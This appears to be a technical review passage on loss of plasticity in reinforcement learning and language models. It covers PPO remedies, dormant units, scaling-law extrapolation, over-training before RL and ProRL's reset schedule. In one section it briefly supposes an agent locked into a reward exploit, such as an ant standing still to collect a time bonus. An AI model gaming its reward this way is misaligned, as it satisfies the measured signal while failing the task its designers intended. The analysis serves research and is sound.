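Many remedies for plasticity loss that had worked for agents with replay buffers failed with PPO. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) trained PPO agents to collect jewels in small mazes over ten rounds. Between rounds they scrambled the input, replaced the 100 training mazes with new ones, or added new mazes to the old. Even when the new mazes came from the same distribution as the old, an agent that continued training did worse than one that started each round with fresh weights.

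| Remedy | What it does | Result in the mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Final-layer reset | Re-initializes the output layers between rounds | Failed under all three kinds of change |
| Plasticity injection | Freezes the output layers and adds new trainable ones | Worse than no remedy under all three |
| CReLU | Uses paired units, one of which always passes a gradient | Worked for swapped and added mazes, not scrambled input |
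| ReDo | Re-initializes nearly inactive units | Some benefit, but worse than no remedy when mazes were added |
| Layer normalization | Rescales the signals within each layer | Restored training scores; inconsistent on unseen mazes |
| Regenerative regularization | Pulls weights toward their initial values | Among the best |
| Soft shrink and perturb | Mixes in a tiny amount of fresh random weight at every update | Among the best, especially on unseen mazes |

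The ranking was similar in CoinRun, a platform game with procedurally generated levels. The most reliable combination was soft shrink and perturb with layer normalization.

The successful partial resets change the weights very little at a time. Soft shrink and perturb replaced one millionth of each weight per update. Without gradients to counter it, the original weight would take about 690,000 updates to halve, whereas BBF's partial reset halves it in one step. Regenerative regularization penalizes distance from the initial weights. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) justifies this by noting that freshly initialized networks learn well, even if nobody knows exactly why trained ones stop.

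A pull of fixed strength can be too strong when the data is stable and too weak after a large change. Galashov, Titsias and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Stationary Learning of Neural Networks with Automatic Soft Parameter Reset*, therefore let the strength adapt during training. They model the weights as drifting back toward their initial distribution. In discrete steps, a drift of this kind has the form

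$$\theta' = \gamma\,\theta + (1-\gamma)\,\mu_0 + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\;\sigma_0\,\varepsilon$$

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and spread of the initial weights and ε is random noise. At γ = 1 nothing changes, and at γ = 0 the weights are completely fresh. Galashov and colleagues report good results in supervised learning and in reinforcement learning with a buffer. They don't report a test on PPO.

### Causes and correlates

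Networks that have lost plasticity often have inactive units, large weights, low-rank features and a sharply curved loss. Because these tend to appear together, it is hard to show which of them reduces plasticity.

*The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the clearest definition of an inactive unit. A unit is dormant if its average absolute output, divided by the average for its layer, is at or below a threshold τ. The ReDo method checks for dormant units at regular intervals, usually with τ at 0.1, then randomizes their incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. Unlike continual backpropagation, it replaces all dormant units at once and ignores the size of their outgoing weights when selecting them.

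Moving targets seem to produce dormant units. The number of dormant units rose when the labels in an image-classification task were repeatedly shuffled, and fell when the labels stayed fixed. It also rose in agents that learned from a fixed set of recorded games, where the inputs stay the same but the learning targets still move. Removing dormant units did not hurt the agents, so those units were doing nothing useful. Across 17 Atari games, ReDo, which recycles dormant units, beat whole-layer resets and an L2 penalty, while recycling random units or the most active ones made performance collapse.

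These interventions are good evidence that dormancy contributes to the problem in such agents, but it doesn't fully explain it. In a preliminary comparison on the ant, Dohare and colleagues found that PPO with ReDo and a light L2 penalty still deteriorated, and did worse than PPO with a stronger L2 penalty alone. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.51 between the share of dead units and accuracy, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation. The correlation for gradient size, another commonly proposed cause, was only −0.11.

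Lyle and colleagues (2023) tried to rule out proposed causes. They trained 128 agents on simple tasks and tested every 5,000 steps how well a copy of each could learn random new functions. Weight size, weight rank, feature rank and the number of inactive units each correlated with better plasticity in some tasks and worse plasticity in others. The team argued that a true cause should have a consistent effect. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) likewise found that none of the usual explanations sufficed in every setting it examined.

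That argument was too strict, because a real cause can correlate inconsistently with plasticity loss when several mechanisms are at work. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by most of the same team, shows that weight growth does harm learning, but that once all of a network's units have saturated, gradients stop flowing and the weights stop growing. The most damaged networks can therefore have smaller weights than moderately damaged ones.

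The 2024 study's best causal evidence comes from experiments that changed one condition at a time. In one, the team added a constant to a network's targets (the numbers it had to predict), then trained it on new targets. The larger the constant, the worse the network learned afterward, even though the first task stayed the same throughout training. This could explain much of the plasticity loss in critics, whose targets grow as an agent improves, but it doesn't apply directly to GRPO, which has no critic.

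They also varied how abruptly a task changed while keeping the total change equal. Replacing 1% of the labels at a time did little harm, but replacing them all at once did a lot. After an abrupt change, the network first has to unlearn its confident old predictions. The updates that do this push many units in the same direction for every input, which leaves some permanently off and others permanently on. A unit that is always on still passes gradients, but it acts as a linear function and adds little to what the network can represent. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) also found less plasticity loss when tasks changed gradually.

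The evidence for curvature is less direct. Where the loss is sharply curved, a small step changes the gradient a lot, so the optimizer overshoots. In 2023, Lyle and colleagues found that sharpness grew much faster under ordinary training than under random steps of the same size. Architectures thought to smooth the loss also preserved plasticity best. But when the team later tried methods that target the shape of the loss directly, none consistently beat layer normalization plus an L2 penalty. The evidence for low rank is weaker still. Dohare and colleagues note that low rank isn't necessarily harmful, and Moalla and colleagues' penalty changed rank, dead units and signal size together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of rank.

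Layer normalization plus an L2 penalty was the best general remedy in Lyle and colleagues' image-classification tests. In their Atari agents, however, the L2 penalty interfered with learning, so they used layer normalization without it. Dohare and colleagues found that normalization worsened the loss of plasticity on a long sequence of digit-recognition tasks, but they used a variant of batch normalization, which works differently from layer normalization.

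These studies also disagree about whether a network ever gets trapped. A 2026 theory by Joudaki and others describes sets of weights that gradient descent can never leave, whatever the objective. For example, two units with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical until something random separates them. If networks reach such weights, they need the random replacements that Dohare and colleagues recommend. But in Lyle and colleagues' 2023 tests, later checkpoints still learned new functions, though more slowly, and did not get stuck early at a high error.

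### Was the ant short of exploration?

Recent work casts doubt on what the ant experiment measured. In continuous control, PPO usually draws each action from a bell curve. The network sets the curve's center, and a separate number, σ, sets its width and therefore how widely the agent explores. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, as σ shrinks, the gradient grows at least in proportion to 1/σ and the sharpness of the loss at least in proportion to 1/σ². Some of the usual signs of lost plasticity can therefore come from a small σ.

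When the changing-friction ant experiment was rerun 100 times per method, σ collapsed along with the reward under standard PPO but stayed higher under the L2 penalty and continual backpropagation. Standard PPO was then trained with σ forced to follow the values from the L2 runs. This agent did about as well as the L2 agent, with rewards of around 4,000, even though it had no L2 penalty or unit replacement. Reducing the learning rate in step with σ² also avoided the collapse, but rewards stayed only slightly above 2,000, so keeping training stable was not enough to make the agent adapt.

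They also ran the final policies without random noise, as engineers often do when deploying a robot. Continual backpropagation then scored about 20% lower than the L2 agent and the agent with forced σ. Its advantage in the original study may have come partly from how it affected exploration.

Grieco and colleagues conclude that σ can fully explain why these remedies work. Their experiment strongly supports that conclusion for this ant, but σ can't explain the image-classification results, which involve no exploration, or Moalla and colleagues' collapsed policies, which had high entropy.

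Their second experiment tested resetting only σ. They trained a simulated robot arm to reach targets, locked one of its joints and continued training. Setting σ back to its initial value of 1, without resetting any of the network's weights, let the arm solve the altered task within 100 iterations. On a real arm with 50 targets, the average score was 0.045 with the reset and about −0.01 without it, though they tested only one trained policy per method. Language models have no σ, and the nearest equivalent is how widely they spread probability over tokens. The result therefore fits the evidence that models with preserved entropy learn a second task better.

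### Would a more plastic policy give up an exploit?

None of these studies tested a reward exploit. When friction changed, the ant's old gait became less effective, so the reward already favored a new one, and the remedies helped the agent adapt. If an exploit still earns the most reward, a network that learns more easily should learn it more thoroughly.

An ant that stands still for a full 1,000-step episode gets about 1,000 points from the bonus for each time step. A good walker gets around 4,000, so training favors walking. If someone mistakenly cut the reward for forward motion until standing still scored higher, continual backpropagation would keep replacing unused units, but nothing in it would make the ant walk.

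Targeted resets are particularly unlikely to remove an established exploit because they spare the most active units. The units that produce the exploit would tend to have high utility, so the algorithm would replace others. An automatic method such as Galashov and colleagues' responds to changes in the data, so it would presumably reset very little when a policy repeats the same exploit and produces steady data.

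Loss of plasticity and lock-in also have different symptoms. When PPO lost plasticity on the ant and in Atari, its reward collapsed. A policy locked into an exploit usually has high, stable reward, which gives an engineer little reason to suspect dead units.

The remedies could still help after someone repairs the reward. A more plastic network would learn faster from any legitimate behavior it sampled, and wider exploration would produce more of those samples. The remedies can also help when a better behavior already earns more but the agent rarely finds it. Juliani and Ash tested this on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent has to find keys and cross several rooms before it earns much. Over 20 runs per method, agents with either soft shrink and perturb or regenerative regularization scored higher than the same agent with neither. The remedies therefore improved on a performance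 plateau without any change to the game's reward.

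## Loss of plasticity in language models

The agents in the control experiments used small networks that learned from scratch. Language models are far larger and are first pretrained on vast, varied text, and either difference could protect them from losing plasticity. They still seem to lose some plasticity during supervised training, usually slowly. It is much less clear whether they also lose it during reinforcement learning.

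### Eight languages and a Vietnamese test

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained eight GPT-style models with 5 to 314 million parameters, not counting the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors). They trained each model on 5 billion tokens of English, then on the same amount of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, and then restarted the cycle with fresh English text. The runs lasted up to 48 cycles.

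After each cycle, the team ran the Vietnamese test described earlier on a copy of the model. They measured the copy's error on held-out text every 95 steps and computed the area under the resulting curve (AUC), in effect the average error over the whole test. A model that learns Vietnamese faster has a lower AUC. So does a model that starts out better at Vietnamese because the other languages taught it something useful, and the measure can't separate the two. For cycle k, the team reported the percentage change since the first cycle:

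$$100\times\left(\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_k}{\mathrm{AUC}_1}-1\right)$$

The two smallest models got worse right after the first cycle. Larger models improved at first, with AUC falling by 0.5% in the 53-million-parameter model and by more than 1.5% in the largest. Eventually the AUC of every model began to rise. The team smoothed each curve and treated its lowest point as the onset of plasticity loss.

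| Parameters (millions) | Onset, in blocks of 5 billion tokens | Onset, in billions of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 30 |
| 12 | 6 | 30 |
| 27 | 16 | 80 |
| 39 | 18 | 90 |
| 53 | 54 | 270 |
| 83 | 54 | 270 |
| 106 | 62 | 310 |
| 314 | 118 | 590 |

These effects are small. In the three smallest models, AUC varied by about 2% depending on which language the model had just been trained on, about as much as the largest model's total improvement. To keep this variation from hiding the trend, the team located the onset using only tests that followed training on Chinese, German or Russian, which help with Vietnamese about equally.

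The onset is also just the start of a decline. The 27-million-parameter model was at its best after 80 billion tokens, but it took about 320 billion for its AUC to rise back to the first-cycle level. Between those points, the model was losing plasticity by this definition but still did better on Vietnamese than it had at first. A slowdown of this size could not by itself explain a policy that stops changing.

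Models can also lose plasticity without abrupt switches between languages. When the team trained the three smallest models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, AUC again fell or held steady for a while and then rose. Plasticity declined more slowly, at least in the 27-million-parameter model, whose AUC took 475 billion tokens to return to its starting level.

The team also looked for the symptoms that researchers had found in small control networks. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became dormant. But in the 12-million-parameter model, which lost the most plasticity, the share of dormant units did not grow after the fifth cycle. Weight size was also a poor guide, since the 106-million-parameter model's weights shrank for twelve cycles while its Vietnamese results got worse. This makes it hard to know what a reset should target. *Do Neural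 Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* reports that recycling dormant units with ReDo helped moderately on image tasks but less on language tasks, though its language model was a T5 cut down to a single block.

### Extrapolating to a trillion parameters

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a power law to the eight onsets,

$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269}$$

where P is the number of non-embedding parameters and T is the onset in blocks of 5 billion tokens. Doubling a model's size delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8, and a tenfold increase delays it by about 6.7. The team concludes that scale postpones plasticity loss with diminishing returns.

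The data supports that conclusion only weakly. The exponent has a standard error of 0.10 and is only 1.7 standard errors below 1, the value at which the onset would grow in proportion to size. A straight line fits the eight points almost as well, although it predicted models left out of the fit less accurately. The onset also tripled between 39 and 53 million parameters, which no smooth curve captures.

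By extrapolating the law, the team estimated 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with one billion parameters and about 9 trillion for one with seven billion. For a model with a trillion parameters, more than 3,000 times larger than any they tested, the formula gives about 109,000 blocks, or 540 trillion tokens. Changing the exponent by one standard error in either direction, while keeping the line fixed at the middle of the data, gives a range of about 190 trillion to 1.5 quadrillion tokens.

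No one has shown that the law holds at that size or that it applies to reinforcement learning. If both were true, a typical run would still be far too short to matter. DeepSeek-AI's R1-Zero run sampled about 5.3 million answers. Even at 10,000 tokens each, they would total 53 billion tokens, about 0.01% of 540 trillion.

However, narrow fine-tuning can slow later learning much sooner. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned pretrained models on about 100 million tokens of PubMed medical text, a fiftieth of the size of one of the language blocks above. When they then fine-tuned successive checkpoints on other tasks, later checkpoints learned mathematics, programming and general question answering more slowly, but there was no such slowdown on more PubMed text.

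They traced part of the problem to the output layer, the matrix W that turns the network's last hidden vector into a score for every token. During training, the error signal g at the output has to pass back through this matrix to reach the rest of the network. The share that gets through is

$$R = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert W^{\top} g\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\right]$$

where the average runs over tokens from the task to be learned. PubMed training lowered R for the three unrelated tasks but not for PubMed itself. When Ren and colleagues restored just the output layer to its pretrained values, the models learned the new tasks substantially better, and also restoring the last four layers added only a little. The benefit was largest where R had fallen most, with a rank correlation of 0.83 across models, tasks and checkpoints.

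This is good evidence that a partial reset can restore plasticity in a language model. But the researchers used the reset to test their explanation and did not try to preserve what the model had learned from PubMed, so how much knowledge the reset erased is unknown. The earlier training was also supervised, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning damages the output layer in the same way.

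### Overtrained models

A billion-parameter model seems to offer a check on the scaling law. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of the open model OLMo-1B to follow instructions. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the 2.3-trillion checkpoint before fine-tuning but worse afterward, by up to 3% on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% on ARC's science questions. Its performance had dropped to that of a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. The team calls this *catastrophic overtraining*. They did not see it in a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

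Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that both results are consistent with their extrapolated onsets of 1.8 and 9 trillion tokens. This agreement only weakly supports the extrapolation, because the two teams measured different things. Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining makes a model more fragile. Adding the same amount of random noise to the weights of small models did more damage to those with more pretraining, as did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. A lower learning rate limits the damage but can keep the model from learning the new task well.

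Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, describe overtrained models as shifted toward plasticity, since they learn new features and forget old ones more readily. Such models are fragile, which is in one sense the opposite of being rigid. They attribute this shift to the common practice of lowering the learning rate late in pretraining, which leaves the model in a more sharply curved region of the loss. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining, forgetting during fine-tuning surged at the point in pretraining where the rate began to fall.

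Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters at a constant learning rate. These models had a higher loss at the end of pretraining, but after fine-tuning they scored 0.3 and 1.1 points higher than models pretrained with the best conventional schedule. The advantage also held in a longer run of 2 trillion tokens.

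The learning rate probably isn't the whole explanation. In their controlled experiments, Springer and colleagues decayed the learning rate to zero in every model and still found that models pretrained for longer were more fragile, although longer runs also spend more steps at low rates. The models in the Vietnamese test trained at a constant rate after warm-up, so decay can't account for their slowdown. The fragility and the slowdown are probably separate problems, and only the slowdown is loss of plasticity. Springer and colleagues left reinforcement learning for future work.

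### Too much imitation before reinforcement learning

Language models usually go through supervised fine-tuning on example answers before reinforcement learning. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when this stage goes on too long. They fine-tuned EvoLM-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 100,000 mathematics examples and saved one checkpoint after 2 passes through the data and another after 32. They then trained both checkpoints with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

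Before reinforcement learning, the over-trained checkpoint solved 15.8% of MATH-500 benchmark problems on the first attempt, against 15.2% for the moderately trained one. But its entropy had fallen from 0.184 to 0.024, and extra attempts raised its score by 11.2 points, compared with 15.3 for the moderately trained checkpoint. It had nearly memorized the training examples, with a training loss of 0.002.

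During reinforcement learning, the over-trained model had much larger gradients than the moderately trained one, yet its weights moved less and its scores improved less. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of lost plasticity. Large gradients can accompany small weight changes because Adam's rescaling and a cap on the gradient's overall size keep a larger gradient from producing a larger step. Successive steps may also have partly canceled out. A narrow policy can have large gradients without any damage to the network. Grieco and colleagues showed this for Gaussian policies, but not for policies that choose among tokens.

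The repair, called *Rejuvenation*, takes place once, before reinforcement learning. It has two steps:

1. It moves every weight partway back toward the base model, the one that had not yet been through supervised fine-tuning:

$$\theta_{\text{fused}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{over}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{base}}$$

   With α at 0.5, this halves the change made by fine-tuning.

2. It restores selected neurons entirely to their base values. To choose them, it runs both models on the same example answers and finds the tokens where their entropies differ most. For each of these tokens, it estimates how much every neuron in the over-trained model contributes to the token's score and selects the top 1%. It then resets every neuron selected for at least one token.

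The first step resembles the shrink-and-perturb resets in Atari agents, but it moves the weights toward their pretrained values instead of random ones, so the model keeps its knowledge of language. Both steps together took about three minutes on one graphics processor.

| Starting checkpoint | Overall before RL | Overall after RL | Mathematics after RL | Other subjects after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
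| Moderately trained | 9.1 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 14.1 |
| Over-trained | 10.0 | 14.9 | 17.5 | 12.2 |
| Over-trained, then Rejuvenation | 5.4 | 17.5 | 19.7 | 15.3 |

The mathematics column averages five benchmarks, the last column averages three multiple-choice tests, and the overall score is the mean of the two groups. Rejuvenation initially cut the model's overall score by nearly half, so part of its 12.1-point gain during reinforcement learning was relearning. Final scores are a fairer comparison. The rejuvenated model finished 2.6 points above the unrepaired checkpoint but only 0.5 above the moderately trained one, so stopping fine-tuning early would have worked almost as well without any reset.

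Even that half-point lead is doubtful. It comes entirely from the three multiple-choice tests. Random guessing would score about 25% on two of them and 10% on the third, and every model in the table scored close to or below those levels after reinforcement learning. The differences may reflect how often a model produced an answer that the grader could read rather than how much it knew.

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B on simulated customer-service tasks. On retail tasks, the success rate after reinforcement learning was 78.3% from the moderately trained checkpoint, 70.3% from the over-trained one and 77.0% with Rejuvenation. On airline tasks, the over-trained checkpoint did best at 19.9%, compared with 16.1% for the moderately trained one and 17.5% with Rejuvenation.

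Most of the benefit came from moving all the weights toward the base model, which alone raised EvoLM-4B's final overall score from 14.9 to 17.0. Resetting neurons added another 0.5. Keeping more of the fine-tuning (α at 0.6) preserved the mathematics score but lowered the score on other subjects to 11.9. Selecting 4% of neurons per token instead of 1% lowered the overall score to 15.6. The ablations don't include a reset of randomly chosen neurons, so it is unclear how much the selection method matters. Applying Rejuvenation to the moderately trained checkpoint raised the overall score from 17.0 to 17.6 but lowered the mathematics score by about a point.

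The over-training in this experiment was extreme. Besides making 32 passes, the team kept the learning rate constant and used no weight decay on EvoLM-4B, to make the damage fully visible. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that 16 passes with a gradually falling learning rate did no clear harm, and that pronounced overfitting appeared mainly with many passes at a high, constant rate.

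It is also unclear whether lost plasticity was the problem. The over-trained policy had almost no variety, so its eight samples per question would often have been too similar to learn from. Rejuvenation both changed the weights and restored entropy, so its success could be due to recovered plasticity or to better exploration. One test would be to raise the over-trained model's sampling temperature, which spreads probability more widely without changing any weights. If further training then improved it as much as the repaired model, the problem was a lack of exploration.

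The experiment addressed a performance plateau, not a reward exploit. Rejuvenation halves the change in the weights since the base model. This would weaken an exploit learned during that training, along with everything else learned, but might not remove it.

### Does reinforcement learning itself reduce plasticity?

Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test in *Learning, Fast and Slow*. They trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on one task with reinforcement learning, then started a new run on HoVer-hard, a set of claims that the model must check against several facts. When the first task was mathematics, accuracy on HoVer-hard dropped to about 0% within 40 steps and stayed there for the rest of the 400-step run. When the first task was physics, accuracy reached 19.9%.

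The team compared these runs with their own method, which also rewrites the model's prompts during training so that the weights have to change less. Models trained this way on mathematics later learned HoVer-hard about as well as the model that had not been trained on mathematics. After physics, they reached 24.2%. Something about ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics had made the next task harder to learn.

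But Tiwari and colleagues measured learning with more reinforcement learning, which stalls even in a healthy network when every sampled answer is wrong. In a separate experiment in the same study, they used a puzzle about finding paths through a graph, which the original model almost never solved. Performance under ordinary reinforcement learning stayed near zero for about 250 steps before it improved, although the model had no earlier reinforcement learning in the experiment that could have caused the delay.

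The speed of the drop on HoVer-hard is also evidence against a rigid network, because a policy that loses all its accuracy in 40 steps is changing quickly. The mathematics model had the additional disadvantage of extra supervised fine-tuning before the first task, which the physics model did not get, so the subject alone can't explain the difference between 0% and 19.9%.

Their other experiment is harder to explain by a complete lack of successful answers. In a single run, they switched the task every 200 steps, from HoVer to predicting the output of computer code and then to physics. On the code task, the model trained only by reinforcement learning began with 18.5% accuracy and never exceeded 21.1%, while their method reached 39.8%. The model therefore got some answers right but still barely improved. It may have solved the same easy problems every time and never the others, in which case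 few groups would have given any signal. It then partly recovered on physics, so it had not permanently lost the ability to learn.

Lost exploration explains most of these results and is consistent with the second-task experiments of Petrenko and colleagues and of Becker and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues found that learning to solve some problems can make a model worse at others, and that training on a policy's own samples favors problems the policy could already solve. But exploration may not always be enough. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports examples that models failed to learn even when they sampled rewarded answers.

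There is also evidence that a model can keep its plasticity through several rounds of reinforcement learning. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained robot-control models that take images and language as input. The models kept learning well on one task after another, even though the training changed only a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA. The proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning extracts very little information from each episode, far less than supervised training does, and so needs little of a network's capacity. If that is right, reinforcement learning should also use up plasticity more slowly than supervised training.

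No study here shows that reinforcement learning itself causes loss of plasticity in a large language model, and lost exploration is the better-supported explanation for the stagnation. The supervised test is still missing. It would involve training both the mathematics checkpoint that was stuck at 0% and the model it started from on correct HoVer answers, then comparing how fast they learn. If the stuck checkpoint learned more slowly, a partial reset might help. If both learned equally fast, a short round of supervised training on correct answers might be enough for reinforcement learning to improve the model again without a reset.

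## Optimizer and reference-policy resets in NVIDIA's ProRL

Engineers can also restart a stalled run while keeping the policy's weights. In ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), researchers at NVIDIA trained a small language model for thousands of steps. They periodically replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the policy being trained, and in the first version they also reset the optimizer's state.

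### What Adam remembers

For each weight w, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of its square:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2$$

It then changes the weight by

$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

where α is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero, so after k updates Adam divides them by 1 − β₁ᵏ and 1 − β₂ᵏ to correct for the low start. The hats mark the corrected values. An optimizer reset sets m, v and k back to zero. The decay rates β₁ and β₂ are usually 0.9 and 0.999, and they have nothing to do with the β of the KL penalty.

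Suppose a weight's gradient has been 1 for a long time, so that m and v are both 1. Then the objective changes and the gradient becomes −1. After k more updates, m is 2 × 0.9ᵏ − 1, which stays positive for six updates. During those six updates the weight moves in the wrong direction by a total of about 2.4 times the learning rate, and it takes 14 updates in total to return to where it was. If Adam's state is cleared when the objective changes, the weight moves one full learning rate in the right direction at every update.

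The average of squared gradients, v, causes a longer-lasting problem. If the gradient shrinks from 1 to 0.1, v still reflects the old, larger gradients, and 1,000 updates later each step is only about 16% of its proper size. A sudden increase in the gradient makes the steps too large, which is the overshoot that Lyle and colleagues described.

At a decay rate of 0.9, old gradients lose half their influence after 7 updates and 99% after 44. At 0.999, this takes 693 and about 4,600 updates, respectively. ProRL's first version made four updates per reinforcement-learning step, so if it used the usual settings, 4,600 updates would take 1,150 steps, more than half of its 2,000-step run.

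Clearing Adam's moving averages also has a drawback. On the first update afterward, the bias-corrected averages equal the current gradient g and its square g², so nearly every weight moves by the full learning rate, however small or noisy its gradient.

### Clearing Adam in Atari agents

Asadi, Fakoor and Sabach (*Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL*, 2023) tested optimizer resets in Rainbow, an Atari agent that learns to estimate future reward. Rainbow computes its learning targets with a frozen copy of its own network. By default it replaces that copy every 8,000 updates, which abruptly changes the objective. Just before a replacement, the cosine similarity between m, Adam's running average of past gradients, and the current gradient averaged 0.389 over 12 games (1 would mean the same direction). Just after, it was −0.002, so the old average was no longer a useful guide to the current gradient.

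The team cleared Adam at every replacement and ran each game ten times. The median score across the games improved at every replacement interval they tried except a single update, which leaves Adam no time to build up an average. Clearing Adam equally often but at random moments helped less, which suggests that stale averages were the problem. Clearing only m did little, but clearing only v was quite effective, as one would expect from its longer memory.

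An agent that replaced its frozen copy and reset the Adam optimizer every 1,000 updates beat standard Rainbow on mean and median score across 55 games. The shorter interval probably doesn't explain this, since changing the interval made almost no difference without optimizer resets.

The benefit of resetting the optimizer seems to depend on an abrupt change in the objective. SAC adjusts its target network gradually, at every update, and clearing Adam's state every 5,000 steps helped it only slightly. Nikishin and colleagues likewise found that resetting only the optimizer left DrQ's training unchanged. In language-model training, replacing the reference policy changes the penalty but not the reward, so there is less reason to clear Adam's state then than in Rainbow, unless the penalty had come to dominate the gradient.

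### ProRL's eight runs

In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model that could already write out its reasoning. They trained it on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, all with rewards that a program could check. They observed that, as training went on, the KL penalty could increasingly dominate the loss and shrink the policy's updates. They therefore replaced the reference policy with a recent snapshot of the policy being trained and reset the Adam optimizer's state at the same time.

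They had no fixed schedule. They watched a validation set and intervened when scores dropped or stopped rising, often changing other settings as well.

| Run | What the team changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Started with every type of problem except instruction following | Scores rose, then training became unstable and they fell |
| 2 | Reset, with all other settings as in run 1 | Scores kept improving |
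| 3 | Added instruction-following problems | The model began repeating its answers without stopping |
| 4 and 5 | Penalized answers that did not end properly | Answers got somewhat shorter; gains later leveled off |
| 6 and 7 | Two resets; 32 samples per prompt instead of 16 | Scores rose again |
| 8 | Doubled the maximum length to 16,000 tokens; back to 16 samples | Small gains on hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

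Run 2 comes closest to a controlled test. Run 1's score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply when it was extended without a reset, whereas run 2, which began with a reset, kept improving. But the reference policy and Adam's optimizer state were reset together, so the comparison can't show which reset mattered. ProRL also doesn't specify whether run 2 continued from the deteriorated weights or from a snapshot saved before the drop. If it used the earlier snapshot, part of the recovery came from the rollback.

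The team tested other parts of the recipe separately. Sampling at a temperature of 1.2 worked better than 0.6 in run 1, and higher temperatures also did better in run 7. Looser clipping of increases in token probability gave the best validation scores, and discarding prompts on which every sample succeeded or every sample failed sped up learning. None of these tests separates the long-run effect of the resets from the effects of the new data, added samples and changed rewards.

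Entropy fell sharply early in training when the team did nothing to prevent it. A higher temperature only delayed the fall, but a small KL penalty, looser clipping and an adaptive entropy bonus each reduced it. A reference reset can't raise entropy directly because it doesn't change the model's weights, and it temporarily turns off the KL penalty that had helped maintain entropy. The monitored divergence is also a poor measure of how far the model has moved in total, because the team measured it from the current reference. It returned to zero at each reset even as the model moved further from its starting point.

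By the end of training, the model had gained 14.7 percentage points on mathematics, 13.9 on code and 54.8 on logic puzzles. The puzzle figure overstates the improvement in reasoning because the starting model consistently formatted its answers incorrectly, and training fixed that. The gains came from the whole training recipe, but the resets helped the model improve past a performance plateau. The endless repetition in run 3 was a different kind of problem, which the team addressed by changing the reward.

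It is puzzling that the penalty could hold the policy back at all, since its coefficient was only 0.0001. In the two-behavior example at the start, a penalty that weak would balance a reward advantage of 1 only at a log-odds gap of 10,000. One possible explanation is the way the team estimated the divergence. For a sampled output, the estimate is

$$x - \log x - 1$$

where x is the reference's probability for the output divided by the policy's. If x is 22,000, so is the estimate, near enough. A few outputs that the policy had made very unlikely but happened to sample could therefore produce a large penalty. The second version of ProRL uses ½(log x)² instead and limits log x to between −10 and 10, so the estimate can't exceed 50. If rare outputs were the trouble, this change alone might have removed some of the need for resets.

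### ProRL v2 and a simpler rival

ProRL v2, which Hu, Liu and colleagues announced in August 2025, trained the same starting model for more than 3,000 steps, mostly with a shorter maximum length. According to NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2*, the team replaced the reference policy on a more regular schedule, every 200 to 500 steps, or sooner if the divergence spiked or validation scores stalled. This time they did not reset the Adam optimizer. The 3,000-step model still outperformed the first version's 2,000-step model, so optimizer resets were not necessary for continued progress. They may still have helped in the first version, because the second also changed the clipping, the way it computed advantages and the penalty on long answers.

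NVIDIA describes the new reference policy as the current policy in one place and as the best checkpoint so far in another. When training is going well, the two are nearly the same. But if the policy has just deteriorated, the best checkpoint would pull it back toward its earlier behavior, while a copy of the current policy would keep it near its current behavior.

The resets may be unnecessary. *JustRL* (2025) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model in a single stage with fixed settings. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 28% to 58% over 4,000 steps. Training improved steadily, without the collapses or plateaus that prompted NVIDIA's interventions, and used half the compute of more elaborate recipes. The same settings also worked on a second 1.5-billion-parameter model. However, the reported benchmarks were all in mathematics, while the clearest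 decline in ProRL's first run was in programming. ProRL's mixture of five kinds of problem may be harder to keep stable.

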